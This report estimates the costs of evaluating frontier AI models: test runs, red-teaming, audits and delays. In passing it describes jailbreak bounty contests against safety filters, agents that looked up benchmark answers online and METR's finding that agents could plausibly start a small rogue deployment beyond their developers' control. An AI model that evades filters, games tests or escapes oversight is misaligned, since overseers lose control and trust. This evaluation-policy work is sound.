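The cost per successful attack is high at very low budgets, because almost every attempt fails. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. Past the low point, more spending isn't worthwhile for a tester, and the cost there gives a rough idea of what the same attack would cost a criminal. But a well-funded attacker might continue past that point, so a developer worried about attacks by governments would need to test at higher budgets. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. If that works, it could reduce r more than any of the shortening methods.

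### What long tasks would cost

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the time that tasks take skilled people with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve them, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. Tokens rose with human time to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With a power of 1, a task twice as long needs twice the tokens, and with 0.7 it needs about 1.6 times as many. The cost of running a test is then

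cost = N × k × T × h^β × P

where N is the number of tasks, k the number of repeats, T the tokens for a one-hour task, h the length of each task in human hours, β the power, and P the price per token.

Running 100 tasks that each take a person one hour, eight times each, would cost 100 × 8 × 5 × $5 = $20,000, using illustrative values of 5 million tokens per run and $5 per million tokens. For tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, the cost is multiplied by 40^β, which gives about $265,000 if β is 0.7 and $800,000 if β is 1.

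AISI also offers a rule of thumb that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. At one billion tokens per run, the same test would cost $4 million. The rule doesn't fit the formula well. Even with β at 1, one billion tokens for a 40-hour task implies 25 million for a one-hour task, five times the value above. But the rule is only meant to give orders of magnitude, and the fitted range is uncertain because individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The fit also uses the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each task, so a tester who set the budget at that level would cut off most of the attempts that would have succeeded.

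The price of $5 per million tokens is probably too high. Under AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, every run cost less than $60, so a run that used all 50 million cost less than $1.20 per million. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs $85, or 85 cents per million. These costs are lower because an agent sends its earlier work back to the model at every step, and AI companies charge much less for text the model has already processed. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis lists $10 per million tokens for new input, $50 for output and 25 cents for repeated input.

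| Test with 100 tasks and 8 repeats (illustrative) | At $5 per million tokens | At $0.85 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1-hour tasks | $20,000 | $3,400 |
| 40-hour tasks, β = 0.7 | $265,000 | $45,000 |
| 40-hour tasks, β = 1 | $800,000 | $136,000 |
| 1 billion tokens per run | $4,000,000 | $680,000 |

MirrorCode, which tests whether models can rebuild existing programs, is a useful check because its tasks are as long as those in the formula. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 almost perfectly rebuilt a bioinformatics program in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. One of the largest tasks cost $2,600 per run. At $251 each, 800 runs would cost about $200,000, and at $2,600 each they would cost $2.1 million. So $4 million looks like a high estimate for a test of week-long tasks, and a few hundred thousand dollars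 is more likely with the models of 2026. Most coding benchmarks spend far less per task, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that many stop at around $1 to $10.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. The $2,600 run took 19 days. A developer can run many tasks side by side, but it can't easily speed up a single run in which each step depends on the one before. A test that long, run just before a release, could delay it by weeks. Epoch AI's regular leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days.

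### Do falling token prices solve the problem?

Tokens are getting cheaper quickly for any given level of ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier) gives a range of 9-fold to 900-fold. Even at the slowest of these rates, a test that cost $800,000 would cost $160,000 a year later.

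But a developer has to test a new frontier model before releasing it, when its abilities are most expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. Their data end in November 2025, and some of their trends rest on only a handful of models. More recent prices show no sign of a reversal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, it cut the price of repeated input by 75%, yet the cost per task on Artificial Analysis' index rose from $3.14 to $3.76 because the model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Artificial Analysis has since moved the index to harder tests, and its page *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists $10.85 per task, though the company may also have changed how it averages the costs.

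List prices can also make a model look more expensive to test than it is. OpenAI charges 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of Fable's cost per task.

At the four-month doubling time, test tasks have to become eight times as long each year. By the formula, tokens per run then grow by 8^0.7 to 8^1, or about four to eightfold, each year. To keep the cost of a run level, the price per token of the newest models would have to fall by the same factor, and it hasn't fallen that fast.

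Testing costs less for a developer some months behind the frontier, because it tests abilities that other companies' models reached earlier, often with a much cheaper model such as DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer also pays only the computing cost of running its own model, not the list price, although processors busy with tests can't serve customers. Cottier suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost "millions of dollars per year". The calculations above are consistent with that estimate for a company that releases several strong models a year and tests each for several kinds of danger.

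### Red-teaming and the price of people's time

Safeguards change between releases, so developers have to pay for much of their red-teaming again each time. Few companies publish what they pay. Anthropic gave some of the clearest figures in early 2025, when it was testing constitutional classifiers, which are filters that block requests for help with dangerous weapons. In a two-month private bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get past an early version. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Hiring experts for those hours at an illustrative $100 an hour would have cost about $300,000.

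Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for a week. The 339 participants spent around 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who passed every level. That is only about $15 an hour because nearly all the participants were unpaid. In 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a larger public contest, which drew 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents for about $170,000 in prizes, or roughly nine cents per attack.

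Public contests are cheap for what they produce, but they can't replace paid experts. A company may not want to show an unreleased model to hundreds of strangers, and a volunteer without training in biology can't judge whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. The prize money also excludes the cost of staff to run the contest and check the entries. For a major release, a few thousand hours of skilled work at $100 an hour would cost several hundred thousand dollars, about as much as the test of week-long tasks, and experts' hourly rates aren't falling the way token prices are.

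Automation replaces some of this labour. Anthropic also tested its filters on 10,000 attack prompts written by a model, and 86% succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4% with them. If each prompt and its answer used 2,000 tokens, the test would cost $100 at $5 per million tokens, so a developer could repeat it after every change. Automation also helps with reading results. The HAL runs produced 2.5 billion tokens of records, which would take one person about 60 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Kapoor and colleagues used a model to search the records from four of the benchmarks, and found agents that had looked up the answers online instead of solving the task.

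So far the savings are greatest when testing for known attacks. Automated attacks had rarely got past Anthropic's filters, but the public participants did so within a week. A developer can use programs to check that old weaknesses stay fixed and save its paid experts for finding new ones. That makes each expert hour more productive, but the developer will probably still need to buy some for every major release.

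## What does a third-party audit cost, and who pays for it?

A full third-party audit covers the whole company, not just one model. It costs more than hiring outside experts to attack a model because auditors need time, access and security arrangements that model testers can often do without. No price for a completed audit of a frontier developer appears to be public. The closest substitute is an estimate by Brundage and colleagues of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit and several million dollars a year for continuous oversight. Donors and taxpayers have paid for much of the outside scrutiny so far, but that may be changing.

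### Why testing a model isn't enough

A careful test of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. Developers have many models, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, and the version that outsiders test may be the best behaved. A developer may also add a tool or relax a filter after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when a larger program splits the work into steps. Strong safeguards on a public product are little use if thieves can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected training system. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier companies have already had AI research stolen.

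Company-wide access helps fill these gaps. Records of processor use can reveal an undisclosed training run, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written release rules when a deadline is close.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs are their own estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

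| Level | Usual length | What the auditors can see | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
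| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision, including all models and training data | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them about anything they can't test. They might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. They would probably miss an ability that takes skill to draw out and anything the company chose to hide.

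AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check whether staff followed the release procedure, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. These checks are enough to catch carelessness and cherry-picked results, but not a secret training run.

An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases where auditors must assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to deceive them, such as checking compliance with a US-China agreement.

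Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. At AAL-3, auditors would need reliable records of what every large group of processors had been doing, software that detects changes in a model's behaviour, and a comprehensive study of the models' internal workings. AAL-4 would require hardware that can prove what it has computed, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Until then, they want every frontier developer to meet at least AAL-1, and the few leading ones to move up to AAL-2 soon.

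Converting the estimates into staff makes them easier to judge. About half of METR's spending in 2024 went to pay, so an evaluator with a $200,000 salary might cost $400,000 a year in all. At that rate, the fee for an AAL-1 audit would pay for three to six people for three months, and $1 million would pay for five people for six months. An AAL-3 audit at, say, $4 million a year would pay for ten people. The estimates for the upper levels are probably too low, because ten people seems too few to watch every major training run and release at a large company, especially as AAL-3 calls for several audit firms and many subcontractors.

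Security raises costs for both the company and the auditor. The company may have to give auditors monitored computers or a place to work on its premises. Another option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor where auditors can run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets, but this has so far been tried only on small systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company asks every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of best practices, which it introduced after incidents in outside testers' environments.

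Auditors have to protect what they learn. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename. METR's *Updates* reports that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

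Most of this security spending is a fixed cost for the auditor, so a firm with several clients can spread it across them. But sharing an auditor creates a risk that one developer's secrets will reach another. Keeping staff in separate groups reduces that risk, though it leaves fewer people to help when one team is short-staffed.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The clearest example of a company-level assessment is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape the companies' control. It had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used those models. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR on the agreements, says METR produced a private report for each company and a public one of more than 300 pages.

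METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR said its broad access let it state that limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Staff time gives a rough estimate of the cost. The assessment ran from February to March, and METR published the report in May. If 10 to 25 people worked on it full time for four months, at $400,000 each per year, it cost $1.3 million to $3.3 million. METR's plans for 2026 suggest a similar amount. In late 2025, METR said its risk assessment programme could use about $5 million the next year, which would have allowed about $2.5 million for each of the two exercises it carried out.

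The estimated cost per company is therefore about $330,000 to $830,000. This estimate excludes the free tokens METR used and the time the companies' staff spent answering questions, preparing access and checking drafts. A commercial auditor would also need to cover insurance and make a profit. METR examined only loss of control, so a full audit that also covered misuse and information security would cost more.

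METR didn't tie the work to a release. For this kind of risk, it considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising than examining each model as it goes on sale, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. Periodic assessment also makes the cost mostly fixed instead of adding a cost for each model, which favours developers with many releases. An annual audit at $4 million would add $4 million per model for a developer with one release a year and $400,000 per model for a developer with ten. The developer with ten releases would probably pay more for its audit because there is more to examine, but not ten times as much.

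METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October, alongside the first. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from the same period, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The reviewers had seen a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data, the sort of evidence an outsider needs to dispute a company's reading of its own results.

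Readers can't check much of that evidence. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material. An audit on these terms can still be worth paying for, but its value to the public depends almost entirely on whether people trust the auditor.

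METR published a lighter review in October, on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. A review like this presumably costs a small fraction of what a months-long assessment does, but the reviewers had no way to find out what the document had left out.

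In October, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six-person team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), but it can't veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). At the rate used above, six people working full time would cost about $2.4 million a year.

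### How long do outside testers get?

Testers who examine a model before its release usually have much less time than an audit needs. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most types of serious risk and most test methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, similarly describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

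miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did the initial research and the author spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The table gives most of the entries for 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
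| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | About three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
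| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the recommended period. METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release, though its evaluation took three weeks. Many developers disclose no dates, so the typical period could be longer or shorter than those in the table. Testers may also need less time for a model that differs little from its predecessor, because they can reuse their earlier work.

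Short windows still limit what testers can find out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks took 19 days, longer than most of the periods in the table. Testers sometimes get no window at all. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

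Saving on testers' pay is an unlikely reason for the hurry. At $400,000 per person per year, a team of five costs about $38,000 for one week and $154,000 for four. Waiting three more weeks could cost a developer far more in delayed sales.

### Who pays, and what do they get for it?

If developers pay their own auditors, as listed companies do, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for the most lenient firm. Financial auditing has a long history of this problem. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

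One remedy is a fee that doesn't depend on the result, but the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. Another is to limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions use limits of 10% or 15%. If a firm's only income were equal fees from nine frontier developers, each would provide 11% of it; with six, each would provide 17%. Auditors may therefore need other business to stay within the limit. Brundage and colleagues also recommend public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. For AAL-3, they would bar the audited company from paying the auditor.

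An auditor funded by donors doesn't need to please a paying client. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, nearly nine times what it spent in 2024. When donors pay, an audit adds little to a developer's costs beyond its own staff time, so it is less of a financial burden on smaller developers. But donors influence who gets audited. METR's first exercise covered four companies, none of them Chinese.

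Donors can also have their own interests. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many evaluators depend on billionaires and foundations with ties to the AI industry, and that people move freely between evaluators and the industry. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and has long worried about catastrophic AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to the movement. Sharing a donor's worry about AI is different from having a financial stake in it, and might make an evaluator harsher on developers. But it can still weaken public trust in the findings, which matters when an audit is heavily redacted and readers have to rely on that trust.

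AEF-1 is meant to address some of these conflicts, partly by requiring evaluators to disclose financial dependence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR staff helped write the standard, so evaluators have partly set the rules for their own independence. Longer waiting periods and fuller disclosure would close most of the gaps, but would exclude some of the few people who know how to do the work.

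Governments can pay for audits without needing repeat business or donations, as they do for AISI's testing. But they struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and they adapt slowly to new models. A government may also have political reasons to favour a domestic company or punish an unfriendly one. Developers can refuse government testers who have no legal right of access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly to avoid giving one institution too much power over AI.

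Free use of models is a less obvious form of payment. METR doesn't accept compensation for its evaluations, but it lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens. One large set of long tasks could use hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of tokens at list prices. Access matters even more, because an evaluator that loses access to a developer's unreleased models can't buy it elsewhere. It may therefore soften its criticism to keep that access, without anyone asking it to. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't fix this. The pressure is much weaker with open-weight models, which METR has evaluated without any involvement from their developers.

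Several of these problems come from letting the developer choose the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay, but they couldn't reward a lenient auditor with more work. The main weakness is that the fee system would be voluntary, so a developer that expected a bad result could stay out. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure because, according to the proposal, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

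### Are there enough auditors?

Demand for auditors is growing quickly. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to CalMatters' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI are using outside evaluators more, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. The companies that signed the White House accord have also pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

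Placing a resident team of six at each of the nine companies that more clearly count as frontier developers would take 54 people and cost about $22 million a year. METR's $71 million could cover that for about three years if METR spent it on nothing else. Finding the people would be harder than paying them. They need to understand frontier models well enough to notice when a test has gone wrong, and some need specialist knowledge of biology, cybersecurity or corporate governance. Many of the people who qualify work for the developers or own shares in them.

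Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture are planning much larger investments. Each expects to put at least $1 billion into evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, enough to employ 500 people at $400,000 each, while AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The money will also support red-teaming and tests of safeguards, so the total isn't the price of an audit. If Accenture receives part of Anthropic's share as fees, it will have a financial incentive to keep Anthropic happy. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

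Spending at that rate could raise specialists' pay before it produces many more specialists, making audits more expensive for every other developer. Partnerships would help somewhat, since a large accounting or consulting firm could handle interviews and records while a small group of AI experts ran the technical work. Brundage and colleagues would also let recent employees of frontier companies do narrow technical tasks on audits as subcontractors, as long as someone without a direct stake in the company led the audit.

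## How large is the whole bill beside the cost of a frontier model?

A frontier developer that builds its own tests, runs them on every major release, hires red-teamers and pays for an audit would probably spend between $10 million and $150 million a year, with a central estimate of about $43 million. OpenAI spent more than 400 times the central estimate on research and development in 2025, so the direct cost is small for the largest companies. Delay can cost them far more. For a small developer, the bill itself is usually a bigger problem than delay.

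### One developer's yearly bill

The estimates below assume two major releases a year in the low case, four in the central case and eight in the high case. The low figure for compliance comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit.

| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests, including a permanent team | 8.2 (reported) | 30 (assumed) | 85 (reported) |
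| Running tests | 0.4 (part assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) |
| Red-teaming | 0.6 (part assumed) | 2 (assumed) | 16 (assumed) |
| Third-party audit | 0.3 (estimated) | 3.4 (part assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| Compliance staff and paperwork | 0.4 (estimated) | 4 (assumed) | 20 (assumed) |
| Total | 9.9 | 43.4 | 151 |

Reported figures come from an organisation's own accounts or budget, and estimated figures come from outside researchers. Entries marked "part assumed" combine a published figure with an assumption.

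In the first row, the low figure is METR's total spending in 2024, and the high figure is AISI's whole £66 million budget at about $1.30 to the pound. Both cover more than building tests, so this row overlaps somewhat with the others. Running the tests costs $200,000, $1 million or $2.5 million per release. The lowest figure is the cost of 800 runs of the cheaper MirrorCode task. Red-teamers work 3,000, 5,000 or 20,000 hours on each release, at $100 an hour.

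The low audit figure is the bottom of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit. The central figure covers a $1 million audit at the next level and a resident team of six, and the high figure covers 25 people. The central case also includes ten compliance staff and the high case includes 50, all at $400,000 per person per year.

Fixed costs make up between 76% and 90% of each total, which favours developers with many releases.

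The row for running tests may be the least certain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) bases that 6% on a single week. Anthropic's total bill for computing and infrastructure was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If half of that was for research, roughly the split Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI in 2025, safety work would use about $540 million of computing a year.

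Much of that probably goes to alignment research and other safety work that isn't evaluation. But if evaluation took even a tenth of it, it would cost $54 million, well above the high entry in the table, and the central total would rise to about $93 million. The share of computing also leaves out salaries. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, so the 6% doesn't measure its whole safety effort.

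### What frontier developers spend on research and training

The best public figures for OpenAI come from its audited accounts. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports that the company spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. The 2025 figure includes $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, which Zitron believes was mostly for training models. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026, a rate similar to OpenAI's in 2025.

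Spending has risen since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, more than for the whole first half. OpenAI told potential partners in July that it expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). That averages $171 billion a year, more than 1,000 times the high estimate for evaluation, though much of it will pay for serving customers.

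None of these sums is the cost of a single model. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Frontier companies have to spend heavily on experiments to find out which ideas work. The percentages therefore depend a lot on what the bill is compared with. The last column below assumes that a final run costs a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 research budget.

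| Yearly evaluation bill | Share of OpenAI's research and development ($19.18 billion) | Share of its research payments to Microsoft ($10.59 billion) | Share of one final training run (assumed $1.9 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, $9.9 million | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| Central, $43.4 million | 0.23% | 0.41% | 2.3% |
| High, $151 million | 0.79% | 1.4% | 7.9% |

The first comparison is the fairest, because both the bill and the budget cover a year's work across the whole company. The last compares a year of evaluation, covering several releases, with a single training run.

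These shares will probably fall if research budgets keep growing as they have. Running tests makes up only 9% of the central bill, so even an eightfold rise in that cost would increase the total by about 65%, from $43 million to $71 million. By comparison, OpenAI's research spending rose by 146% in 2025.

### An early estimate, and whether such estimates run low

The Future Society's memo made a similar comparison in December 2023, during the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. It estimated that complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version, would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model.

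The memo's investment figure covers chips, other hardware, a year of staff and electricity. For GPT-4, it comes to about €457 million, including an estimated 25,000 chips at $12,500 each. The compliance figure assumes that a developer would add five people for three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000. Outside experts would charge $3,000 a day for ten days a month. Documentation and quality management would cost a flat €360,000, based on the European Commission's assessment.

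| Training computation (operations) | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The share falls so steeply because the memo assumes that internal testing takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in computation. As a result, the compliance cost rises by only about 70% from the smallest model to the largest, while the investment grows 33-fold. The memo does allow for more failures among larger models, with 90% of the largest needing a second outside evaluation.

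Two other choices keep the percentages low. The memo counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can use them again for the next model. It also left out the red-teaming that companies were already doing, because it covered only the extra cost of the law. The central estimate for 2026 is about $11 million per major release, roughly seven times the memo's figure for its largest model. As a share of spending, the two are still in the same range because research budgets have grown so much.

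Official estimates of compliance costs may generally be too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. One rule it examined would have required developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters to report quarterly to the US Commerce Department. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups objected that the estimate was far too low.

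Rinehart's evidence is weaker than those objections. He asked three chatbots to play compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the first year of the reporting rule, Claude estimated 1,140 hours, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280, which is below the official figure. None of these figures measures what a company spent. Rinehart also cites a government review that shows agencies making mistakes in both directions. One had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million, and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

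The highest estimate, 1,140 hours, would cost $228,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, which hardly changes the total. If total compliance costs in the central case tripled from $4 million to $12 million, the whole bill would rise from 0.23% to 0.27% of OpenAI's 2025 research budget.

### Alexander and Krishnan on what the budget leaves out

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that proposed American safety laws would barely slow the country's AI companies. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research spent about $5 million and $15 million a year on tests like those the laws would require, and allowed $25 million for a company that had to pay higher salaries. That was at most 0.1% of the $25 billion to $75 billion cost of training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity,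 staff and delay, and suggested 1% instead. He thought third-party audits and tracking the location of chips might later add another 1%.

The $25 million seems fairly reasonable, since it lies between the low and central totals in the table. The training cost looks too high, because OpenAI spent less than $25 billion on all its research and development in 2025. But $25 million is 0.13% of that whole budget, which is close to the share Alexander gave. It would be 1.3% of an assumed $1.9 billion final training run, not counting any cost of delay.

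Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, objected that a budget comparison doesn't work because no company can separate safety work from everything else it does. Evaluators need engineers' time, meetings and approvals, which slows other work. His example was Facebook's legal department, which he put at about 2,000 of 80,000 employees. He argued that lawyers slow the business by far more than their 2.5% share of the staff would suggest, although they also prevent expensive mistakes. He also worried that more compliance work would put off the young researchers AI companies most want to hire.

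Alexander answered that his 1% already included this friction, in the form of complexity, staff and delay, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan was willing to accept 1% to 2% as a reasonable estimate of the extra cost. He still disagreed with Alexander's treatment of friction as a tax, because he saw it as a limit on how fast a company can move.

That difference matters a great deal over time. Suppose a developer's computing power grows fourfold a year. If it permanently loses 1% of that power to a tax, its delay in reaching any given level of computing is

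ln(1/0.99) / ln(4) ≈ 0.007 years

or less than three days, and the delay never gets longer. If testing instead makes all its research 5% slower, the developer is 18 days behind after one year and 36 days behind after two. Krishnan didn't estimate the slowdown, and the 5% here is only an illustration.

Alexander is right that nobody should add friction to a number that already includes it. But his number is an informal guess by unnamed people, and there is no clear reason for friction to be ten times the testing budget. A cheap test that delays a release by a month creates more friction than an expensive one that finishes early. Krishnan's Facebook example is also inconclusive. He gave no measure of how much faster Facebook would be with fewer lawyers, and a company may hire more lawyers because it is already large and complicated.

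Better evidence would come from developers' own records. The most useful figure would be the number of days that pending test results alone delayed each finished model's release. Records of what researchers were waiting for, before and after a company adopted a new testing requirement, would show whether work had slowed more widely. Comparing heavily tested releases with lightly tested ones would be less reliable, because developers test their most capable models most heavily, and those may take longer to finish anyway.

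Some of this could become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. The three measures don't include time spent waiting for safety tests, but evaluators working inside a company could presumably collect it.

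### What does a delay cost?

If a new model would add M dollars a year to a developer's margin, and testing delays its release by w weeks, then

cost of delay = M × w / 52

If M is $10 billion, a four-week delay costs about $770 million, roughly thirty times a $25 million testing bill. A one-week delay costs $192 million, and a one-day delay costs $27 million, slightly more than the testing bill.

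This gives another way to check Alexander's 1%. For a $25 billion model, 1% is $250 million, which leaves $225 million after paying for the tests. With a $10 billion margin, that covers about eight days of delay and leaves nothing for other friction. So 1% could be about right if testing usually delays a release by a week, but much too low if it often adds a month.

A $10 billion margin is plausible for a leading company, but only if "margin" means sales minus the direct cost of serving customers. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports $17 billion for the third. Revenue increases of $5 billion or more in a quarter could yield an extra $2.5 billion of margin.

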